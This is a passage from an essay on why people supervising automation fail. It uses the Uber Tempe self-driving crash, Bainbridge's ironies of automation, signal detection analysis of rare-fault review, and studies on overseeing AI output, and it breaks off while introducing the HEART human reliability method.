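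The Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were both shut off when Uber's system was driving, might have done better. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

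Uber and Volvo had regarded the two systems as incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and agreed which system should have priority, so the problem was difficult but solvable. The NTSB criticized Uber for switching off a safeguard without replacing all of its capabilities.

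Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the operator's view of Herzberg in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. In a police test at the site four days later, an officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so the test probably overstates how far away an ordinary driver would notice a pedestrian. The NTSB also allowed for the curve in the road, because drivers in a curve do not usually scan outside their lane and the car left the curve only 3.9 seconds before impact.

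The operator looked up one second before impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to brake. This estimate looks cautious. The Board seems to have subtracted the car's stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact, but in that time a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at full speed. The Board's own distances give about 2.6 seconds from the end of the curve, or 4.2 seconds from the first radar detection.

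The operator looked up before the alert sounded, so the alert did not prompt her to look. It would have been of little use anyway, because nobody can stop a car from 40 mph in a fifth of a second. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging, though that was a routine handover and people can react faster in an emergency.

### What the job asked for and what people did

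Under Uber's procedures, the operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, take over in an emergency and report unusual events on the tablet. Until autumn 2017, two people shared this work. One sat ready to drive while the other monitored the car's path on a laptop and logged events. Then Uber installed the tablet, which made logging simpler, and gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that this let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' self-driving unit Cruise, used two people.

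The lone operator now had more to do, and the tablet sometimes required her to look away from the road. This weakness in the job does not explain where she was looking that night, because she had last used the tablet 19 minutes before the crash. The loss of the second person also mattered because a colleague might have seen Herzberg, and few people would watch television at work with a colleague in the next seat.

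Several parts of the work differed from what Uber's managers and designers had imagined.

| Work as imagined | Work as done |
|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | She looked towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving |
| Operators do not use phones while driving | Uber caught 18 operators breaking this rule between April 2017 and February 2018 |
| Supervisors spot-check the cabin videos | They did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a violation |
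| The operator takes over in an emergency | The system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Pedestrians cross at crosswalks | Operators routinely met pedestrians crossing elsewhere |

Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is one reason for such gaps. Checking and preparing take time away from getting the work done, so people check as much as seems necessary and then move on. They may skip a check because the result is nearly always fine, or because someone else will look at it later. People keep using these shortcuts because they save time and usually work, so when one fails, the person may have worked exactly as on any other day.

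The trade-off fits Uber's supervisors well. Reviewing hours of uneventful video is slow, so it must have seemed more efficient to wait for a report and then look at that operator's recordings. The trade-off fits the operator less well, because watching a show saved her no time and served no goal of the job, although it may have made a dull evening pass more quickly.

She could have learned from experience that looking away was safe. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. If, to invent a rate, the car would hit someone on one trip in 500 unless the operator stepped in, an operator would have an 86 per cent chance of completing 73 trips without meeting such a situation. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, so at that rate the company would have met about 100 of these situations. The company was therefore much better placed than any operator to learn how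 often the car needed help. The operator also got little correction while driving. On her first loop that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break and without consequence, on the same street where the crash happened 23.5 minutes later.

In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker warn against treating every gap between imagined and actual work as a fault to eliminate. They call human variability "an indispensable asset", because designers never foresee all the conditions workers will meet and somebody has to handle the rest. In one of their examples, teams of anaesthetists received a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, staff had to plug in, label and rearrange its channels so that the display would show rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so regularly that they called the rearranged display the "normal" screen.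 A rule against changing the settings would have made their work more uniform and probably less safe.

Hollnagel and Dekker support their argument with cases like this one and do not measure how often variability helps or harms. The cases do show that departing from the designed method can be part of doing a job well. Rasmussen similarly observes that instructions leave out local conditions and a worker's other tasks, so in practice nobody follows them to the letter, and workers can mount an effective strike by obeying every rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule. The violation explains little unless the investigator also knows how often people broke the same rule when nothing went wrong.

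The anaesthetists departed from the designed method to monitor their patients, but the Uber operator who watched a television show was not making up for anything missing from the car's design. An investigator should therefore ask what purpose a deviation served. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers directly, for example, what obstacles managers are putting in their way and which of their job's requirements is the stupidest. Uber might have learned from such questions how hard its operators found it to sit for hours with almost nothing to do.

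### How practice drifts towards the limit

Nothing in the NTSB's report suggests that anyone at Uber wanted less safe tests. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organisation's work can become less safe without anyone intending it. People have some freedom in how they work, within three limits: the cost at which the firm fails, the point at which the workload becomes unacceptable, and the point at which the work stops being safe. Within these limits, they constantly try slightly different ways of working, which Rasmussen compares to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. These variations would have no overall direction on their own, but managers press for lower costs and workers prefer less effort, and both pressures favour variations that move practice towards the limit of safety.

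Rasmussen gives no equation, but a simple mathematical version of his picture has a surprising result. Let d be the distance between present practice and the limit of safety, and let m be the average movement towards it each week. If random variation is added to this steady movement, the average time until practice first reaches the limit is

average time = d / m

With d = 10 and m = 0.1, the average is 100 weeks. The formula does not include the size of the random variation, so more variation makes the date harder to predict but does not change the average. A firm that replaced its erratic workers with steady ones would still reach the limit after 100 weeks on average, unless it also reduced the pressure.

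This version assumes that people do not see the limit coming and turn back, and Rasmussen explains why they often can't. In a system with several safeguards, breaching one has no visible effect as long as the others hold, so the safeguards can decay one after another without anyone noticing. One person's margin then depends on what other people have done to their safeguards. Rasmussen's diagram of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster includes separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths, schedules and crew working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to keep costs down in their own area, and none could see the whole system.

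Some of this happened at Uber. The tests seemed to be going well, the tablet made logging easier, and the company wanted more cars on the road, so it removed the second operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called both this decision and the operator's inattention "automation complacency". The other evidence for drift is weaker, because an investigator needs measurements from at least two dates to show that practice drifted, and only the change in staffing clearly meets this standard. Supervisors rarely checked the videos, for example, but they may never have checked them more often.

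Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that organisations migrate towards accidents under pressure to cut costs. All four ended in disaster, so, as with Reason's latent failures, we can't tell from them how often firms drifted this way without an accident. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker regards drift into failure as a large part of the remaining risk in aerospace, but acknowledges that it is hard to model in the usual terms of operator and organisational failure.

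Rasmussen doubts that safety campaigns can solve the problem, because they work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. Widening the margin may also fail, since people tend to adapt and use it up. He thinks making the limit visible and letting people practise near it is more promising. Uber had recordings of how long its operators looked away from the road, and it knew how its system would behave in an emergency. Combining them would have shown managers how little time an operator might have left after a long glance away.

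### Linking the functions

Drift explains how safeguards weaken over months, but an investigator also needs to explain how they failed together on one evening. Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) for this purpose. *Introduction to FRAM*, a guide on the method's website, sets out the idea behind it, that failures and successes have the same source in the variability of everyday performance. The analyst first identifies the functions, meaning the things that people or machines must do for everyday work to succeed, and describes each one by up to six aspects. The operator's function of watching the road and taking over illustrates them:

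- **Input** starts the function. Here it is what the operator can see on the road, together with any alert.
- **Output** is the result, in this case steering or braking.
- **Preconditions** must hold beforehand. The operator has to be sitting ready, with her hands and foot near the controls.
- **Resources** are what the function needs while it runs, such as her attention and, before the autumn of 2017, a second person's.
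- **Control** is whatever supervises or regulates the function, such as the ban on phones and the supervisors' checks.
- **Time** covers when the function must happen and how long it may take. The operator had a few seconds.

The analyst then considers how each function normally varies, and links two functions wherever the output of one becomes an aspect of the other. A simplified model of the Tempe crash has six functions.

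| Function | What happened | Where its output leads |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying objects | The type kept changing, so the prediction came late | Input to Uber's emergency braking |
| Uber's emergency braking | It waited a second, then planned only a gradual slowdown | The alert is an input to the operator's watching |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving | Its warning would have been another input to the operator's watching |
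| Staffing the cars | One operator instead of two | Resource for watching, and a source of reports for supervisors |
| Checking on operators | Rare, and usually after a report | Control over watching |
| Watching the road | The operator looked down for five seconds | Steering and braking |

The braking depended on the classification, and the operator was supposed to compensate if both were late. How well she could do so depended on how many people were in the car and whether anyone enforced the rules. Nothing in this model had broken. The car's system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, and the braking worked as Uber had designed it.

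Uber's video checks depended on the second operator, so the two were not separate layers of protection. Supervisors usually looked at a video after someone had reported a violation, and Uber encouraged operators to report one another. The colleague in the next seat was the person best placed to report an operator for watching television. When Uber removed that colleague to save labour, it probably also removed much of the information its supervisors relied on. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at this operator's videos before the crash.

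Hollnagel borrows "resonance" from physics, where small pushes at the right moments can make a swing go very high. In FRAM, ordinary variations in several functions can likewise reinforce one another and produce an effect out of proportion to any one of them. At Tempe, the operator's five-second glance down coincided with a software prediction that came more than four seconds late. She had looked down many times that evening, including 23 times in the last three minutes, and only seven of those 23 glances lasted three seconds or more. She might have braked in time if this glance had been two seconds shorter, and it might have done no harm if the software had kept its record of Herzberg's earlier positions.

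FRAM is limited as an explanation because it gives no probabilities, and two analysts can choose different functions and draw different links for the same accident. An analyst who knows the outcome will naturally include the functions that mattered. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) himself advises people not to use the method unless they know the theory behind it. But unlike a diagram of a single accident, a FRAM model describes everyday work, so a team can draw it before anything has gone wrong and ask what would happen if two functions were late on the same day. If Uber had drawn the links between staffing, reporting and supervision in 2017, it might have noticed what else it was losing when it removed the second operator.

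### Conditions and choice

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

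This ranking does not follow from the facts alone. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but so would Volvo's braking in most of the simulated variations. In a simulation Uber ran after the crash, a newer version of its software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. If we judge causes by what would have prevented the death, there is a strong case for each of the three. The Board singled out the operator in its statement of cause but addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

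The mismatch account explains much of what happened. A glance that had been harmless all evening became fatal because the time available for inattention had suddenly shrunk to a few seconds. The account also explains why no other safeguard made up for the glance, and why the operator had so little warning from experience. It applies to Herzberg too. The median had a pattern of bricks that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood strongly indicated impairment, and the NTSB could not tell whether she misjudged the car or expected it to slow down.

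The account explains the operator's phone use less well. Uber had taught her the rule against using a phone, and she could lose her job for breaking it. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue and ruled out ignorance of how the system worked. She put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, and the show was already streaming when she reached the public road. People don't choose to let their attention wander after half an hour of monitoring, but she arranged this distraction before the trip started, so no working condition on that trip can account for her decision.

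Conditions on earlier trips might still explain the operator's behavior. The NTSB describes her long glance on the first loop as deliberate, but it also calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". These descriptions are compatible if she had learned from months of uneventful driving that the car could drive without her. Landsberg explains her behavior this way, noting that she had made the same trip successfully 73 times. This is plausible, but many people do boring jobs without watching television. Prosecutors later charged her. A court has to ask what she could fairly have been expected to do, and reconstructing her situation can inform the answer but not settle it.

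The best evidence would be how other operators behaved in the same job. If most of them looked at their phones on quiet stretches, the job itself was producing the distraction, and replacing this operator would have achieved little. If hardly any did, her own choice explains much more. Uber found 18 violations, so she was not the only one, but that count can't show how common the practice was because supervisors mostly checked operators whom somebody had already reported. Uber had cameras in all its test cars, and reviewing a random sample of a few dozen drives would have given a rough answer before anyone was hurt.

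## Why supervising automation is hard for people

The Uber operator was watching television, but her job would have been hard even for someone who tried to do it properly. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that even conscientious people do such jobs badly. Automation leaves them the tasks that designers could not automate and takes away the practice that would have prepared them for those tasks.

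### The tasks that are left over

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks usually include monitoring the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output moves there smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings around the target. The finer parts of this skill, such as how much to adjust and when, fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He has to wait to see the effect of each adjustment, and if the output swings, he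 can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged. He also usually takes over because something has gone wrong, when he needs more skill than usual. In terms of the earlier bell-curve example, his settings vary more when the tolerance is narrower.

Finding a fault requires knowledge, which people retain by using it and seeing whether it works. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. If so, the loss of skill is hard to notice at first, because the former manual operators can keep a plant running well for years while newer staff have no way to learn what they know.

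Sometimes the overseer never had the knowledge needed to supervise the system. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software meant to reduce the differences from earlier 737s, and Boeing insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no further training. When the software forced the nose down, the pilots had to diagnose a system nobody had told them about.

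An overseer who takes over also needs a picture of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. This picture consists more of predictions and decisions that will be useful later than of raw readings. An overseer who has to act at once must act without it. Someone who reviews an AI system's finished work is in a similar position, because she sees the result but made none of the decisions that led to it.

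Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and examples, and her paper contains few measurements of how much skill people lose or how quickly. But her reasoning leads to a useful prediction that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their overseers get the least practice. A manager who looks only at the failure rate would probably expect these systems to need the least training.

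### Watching for something that rarely happens

People are poor at monitoring. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms must do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults. But somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail, which happens even more rarely.

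One traditional remedy for inattention is to make the operator log the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the system can no longer compensate.

People miss things because their attention fades, but also because the things are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers look for a tool in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, observers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent of the pictures contained one, they missed 30 per cent, according to Fleck and Mitroff in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, where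 prevalence is the share of items that contain a target.

The difference was even larger in a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Expectation may not explain the whole gap, because players also had very little practice at recognising the rarest items, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

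The evidence from medicine is mixed. The trade article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which participants missed 30 per cent of breast cancers in the clinical setting but only 12 per cent of the same cancers when cancers were common. The two settings may also have differed in other ways, such as how busy the readers were. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which Fleck and Mitroff cite, found that prevalence did not significantly affect how accurately readers detected disease.

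### Where an ideal observer would draw the line

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions based on uncertain evidence, separately measures how well people can tell faults from normal operation and how readily they raise the alarm. A person who misses more faults when faults are rare may be just as able to recognise them but less ready to raise the alarm.

Suppose a reviewer inspects items one at a time and flags those she thinks are faulty. She forms an impression of how faulty each one looks, but some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between her average impression of faulty items and her average impression of sound ones, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is how faulty an item must look before she flags it. Passing a faulty item is a miss, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. A higher criterion means more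 misses and fewer false alarms. To reduce both, she needs greater sensitivity.

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, explain how to find the best criterion, on the usual assumption that impressions of sound and faulty items follow bell curves of equal width. If sensitivity is 2 and impressions are measured from the midpoint, sound items average −1 and faulty items +1. An impression of strength x is then e^(2x) times as probable from a faulty item as from a sound one. If 1 item in 100 is faulty, sound items outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so an item is more likely to be faulty than sound only if e^(2x) is greater than 99. This requires x to be greater than ln(99)/2, or about 2.30. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should set her criterion there.

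The general formula also allows for misses and false alarms that differ in cost:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(sound items / faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

With a sensitivity of 2, she misses a share Φ(c − 1) of the faulty items and wrongly flags a share 1 − Φ(c + 1) of the sound ones, where Φ is the function from the earlier example.

| Items that are faulty | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Faulty items missed | Sound items flagged |
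|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

As faults become rarer, the share this reviewer misses rises from 16 to 90 per cent, although her eyesight and effort have not changed. Out of 10,000 items with 100 faults, she finds about 10 faults, misses about 90 and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 errors. Somebody who passed every item without looking would make 100 errors, so by this measure her inspection is barely better than none.

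Few organisations would choose this measure, because they hire a reviewer when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the ideal reviewer finds 44 of the 100 faults and raises about 158 false alarms. If it is 99 times as bad, the harm of a miss offsets the rarity of faults and she finds 84 of them, but she also flags about 1,570 sound items, so roughly 19 out of 20 flags are wrong. Whoever handles those flags will probably press her to raise fewer. She can't tell from an instruction to "be careful" which of these rows the organisation wants.

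Better information helps more than a different criterion. Suppose 1 per cent of items are faulty and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If clearer displays or more time raised her sensitivity from 2 to 3, she would miss 51 per cent of the faults instead of 90, with only about 12 false alarms. Anthropic's two repairs for its faulty training environments, described earlier, differ in the same way. Stricter criteria for dismissing a flag should reduce misses but increase false alarms, while more precise flags could reduce both.

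Despite the low-prevalence effect, a more reliable machine still improves the final output. A reviewer who minimises total errors across 10,000 items lets about 540 faults through when a tenth of the items are faulty, and about 90 when a hundredth are. A tenfold drop in the machine's faults therefore produces a sixfold drop in the faults that remain after review. The reviewer's own catch falls from about 460 of 1,000 faults to about 10 of 100, so an organisation that still counted on her to catch roughly half of all faults would be badly wrong.

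### People move less far than the ideal observer

Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 experiment shows how far real people shift their criterion. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 photographs of ordinary objects, in blocks where 50, 10 or 2 per cent of the displays contained one. The results below are for the ten who could not change an answer. The last three columns are calculated from the group's average miss and false alarm rates, and the ideal criterion assumes equal costs.

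| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion | Ideal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 1.04 |

Sensitivity stayed the same while misses tripled. Between the first row and the last, the observers' criterion rose by 0.78, about three quarters of the ideal rise of 1.04. They missed 31 per cent of the rare tools, compared with about 20 per cent for an ideal observer, because they leaned towards answering "absent" even when half the displays contained a tool. These figures are rough, since the false alarm rates in the top and bottom rows are each based on only six or seven false alarms.

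*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, observers' criteria rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the change in sensitivity was small and could have been chance. (These standard deviations describe how the criterion varies in the samples, so the figure can't be compared with the 0.78 above.) Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true average is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

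People also shift their decision criterion too little when payoffs are unequal. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which participants earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as for a low one. The ideal criterion was −0.4, a bias towards answering "high". Participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, about a third of the way from neutral to the ideal, and those with symptoms averaged 0.05, a slight bias towards "low". *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports a larger set of experiments, with about 200 people in each condition, in which participants' biased criteria were always less extreme than the ones that would have earned them most.

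This sluggishness protects against misses when faults become rare. In the example with a sensitivity of 2, a reviewer who moves her criterion only half as far as the ideal would miss 56 per cent of the faults instead of 90. But when a manager tells her that misses are very serious, it also keeps her from lowering her criterion as far as she should. Money may not be enough to change this. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had almost no useful memory to go on and faced serious consequences for one kind of error, so the sensible course was to give the safe answer nearly every time. They still used the weak evidence. Average rates of the critical error were no lower than 25 per cent in the first experiment, even with a reprimand after each one, and a personal financial penalty in the second made little difference. In visual search, however,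 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although prevalence had the stronger effect.

### Haste, wandering thoughts and feedback

A shift in criterion describes what people do but doesn't explain it. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that observers who keep correctly answering "absent" start to give up searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the rare tool only after pressing the wrong key. To test this, they let the other ten participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

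Before corrections, this group missed 8, 19 and 27 per cent of the tools as they became rarer, much like the first group. After corrections, the figures were 4, 10 and 10 per cent. Nobody told the participants when they were wrong, so they had recognised most of their misses themselves. Leplat and Rasmussen's point about unkind environments applies here, because adding one key made many errors harmless. The difference between 4 and 10 per cent was not statistically significant, but an experiment with ten people could easily miss a real effect of that size.

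Correction is a limited remedy because it helps only people who know what they have missed. The low-prevalence effect was also harder to reduce with more difficult X-ray images of luggage. Fleck and Mitroff themselves thought haste was unlikely to explain the effect in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, compared with the 3 to 5 seconds baggage screeners spend on a bag.

People may also miss rare targets because they stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets at 10 or 50 per cent prevalence, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. This would connect the low-prevalence effect to the older research on vigilance. But inattention cannot fully explain the results of Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. If people had answered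 "absent" without looking on 23 per cent of the displays in the rarest block, misses would have risen from 10 to 31 per cent, as they did, but false alarms would have fallen only from 0.70 to about 0.54 per cent. They actually fell to 0.06 per cent, so something else must have changed too, such as the criterion or a habit of pressing one key.

Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments where observers were told after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing there, so people learn to expect nothing. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, the opposite happens. As one category becomes rarer, they widen it to include items they would previously have left out.

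An overseer's feedback is often lopsided. If she stops a sound item, somebody has to deal with the delay and may well complain, but if she passes a faulty one, the harm may appear months later or in another department. This would probably raise her criterion for stopping items, even if everyone had told her to be cautious. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the opposite effect and made them flag too much.

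If people miss rare targets because they do not expect them, planting extra targets should help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls, where 10 per cent of the displays contained a T. When the students also got 50 practice displays with feedback, they found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But in a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more readily at things resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more of the display. An overseer trained this way would probably get better at finding the faults that somebody had thought to plant. Bainbridge had seen a similar limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce unknown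 faults. Planting targets may also add little where two people already check each case, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve on double screening.

### When the machine gives advice

An overseer usually knows how well the system has done in the past and often sees its conclusion about the case in front of her, and both affect how she checks.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually worked. It differs from a lapse of vigilance because the overseer may be alert but looking at something else. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. One reason is that an hour of checking prevents less harm when faults are rarer. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds a fault if there is one. If one item in ten is faulty, an overseer finds a fault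 every ten minutes on average. If one in a thousand is faulty, finding one takes almost 17 hours. If each fault does the same harm, an hour of checking prevents a hundredth as much harm in the second case.

It is hard to judge whether a person supervising an automated system checks it too little without knowing how bad a fault would be and what else she could do with the time. Her employer may know more about the risk than she does, as Uber did, and has a stronger reason to pay for her attention.

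Workload also affects how much people rely on automation. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that people were willing to let a computer assign most tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An organisation that assumes busy people will rely more on the machine could therefore be wrong about when its overseers intervene.

Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Even an ideal observer would make some of these errors, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. In this example, 1,000 of 10,000 items are faulty, and a machine flags 900 of the faulty items and, by mistake, 450 sound ones. Only 100 of the 8,650 unflagged items, or 1.2 per cent, are faulty. A person who checks them with a sensitivity of 2 and minimises total errors will miss 89 of those 100 faults. Two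 thirds of the flagged items are faulty, so she lowers her criterion for them and wrongly confirms about 26 per cent of the machine's false alarms. Without the machine, she would have flagged only 2 per cent of sound items.

| Who decides | Faults missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 539 | 161 | 700 |
| Machine alone | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Person who checks the machine | 169 | 121 | 290 |

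The person and the machine together make far fewer errors than either would alone, even though the person shows both forms of automation bias. To show that someone is biased in a stronger sense, an experimenter has to establish that she follows the machine more than its accuracy justifies, not just count the times she followed it and was wrong.

The pair also misses more faults than the machine alone, 169 against 100, because she overrules about 80 correct flags. If misses matter most, adding this person has made the system worse. A different criterion would help, but someone would first have to notice the problem, and an organisation that records only total errors would see a large improvement.

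The example assumes that the person's impressions are independent of the machine's. In practice, a fault that the machine misses may also be hard for people to see, and a confident explanation from an AI system may change how an item looks to her. In either case, she would add less than the table shows.

Experiments with real operators also found gains and losses. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge describes, operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but that an autopilot improved control in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. An aid seems most likely to justify the effort of checking it when people have a lot to do.

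### Checking what an AI system produces

People who check AI output face these difficulties and another that Bainbridge saw in the computers of her time. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and more quickly, so the overseer cannot follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since it is unclear why the overseer's judgement should settle which results to accept if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

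A person supervising an automated system can often verify an answer that she could not have produced, and a domain expert can redo a sample of the work. But redoing the work takes time that automation was supposed to save.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. Small groups had 20 minutes to check the grades an OpenAI model had given to 82 answers to university test questions, using a sample solution. Participants often tried to check every answer, even though they had less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating.

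Other participants looked for points the AI had awarded unjustly, using what they had learned of its strengths and weaknesses, or concentrated on borderline cases. Some chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That is understandable in a tedious task, but it may steer people away from the answers where grading errors are hardest to see. The researchers wanted to learn how people experience oversight and what an interface should offer them. They reported no detection rates, so we cannot tell from the workshops which approach found the most errors.

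*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which overseers failed to detect inaccurate AI output or introduced errors and biases of their own. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. The pair in the table above achieves the third aim if measured by total errors, but not by misses. An organisation therefore has to decide what it wants from its overseers before it can judge whether they are succeeding.

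Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Faas and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and others, who argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of her own actions, and wants to do the job well. An organisation can give her the power to intervene by adding an override button, but the other conditions depend on how much time she has, what she can see, how tired she is and what the job is like. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

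The wish to do the job well can also lead operators to do things that managers dislike. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This broke the rules, but it gave the operators practice that the automatic system had taken away. Bainbridge thought that skill matters to operators partly because it lets them know they could take over if they had to. She considered monitoring without this skill one of the worst kinds of job, both very boring and very responsible.

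## Estimating how conditions change the chance of error

An organisation whose overseers are short of time and rarely learn of their mistakes may be able to afford to fix only one of these problems. To choose which, managers need to know how much each raises the chance of error. Human reliability analysis is the attempt to quantify such effects. It developed mainly in nuclear power, where engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves and wanted comparable figures for operators. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, found 72 tools and acronyms and judged 17 of the methods potentially useful to Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

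### A base rate and its multipliers

One of the simplest methods is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). Jerry Williams outlined it in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, and analysts have since used it in nuclear plants, aviation, railways and medicine.

The analyst first chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a base probability of error under perfect conditions. The next step is to choose from a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each has a maximum effect, which is the most by which it can multiply the probability of error. Finally, the analyst judges how far each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the assessed proportion. The formula is

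error probability = base probability × [(E₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

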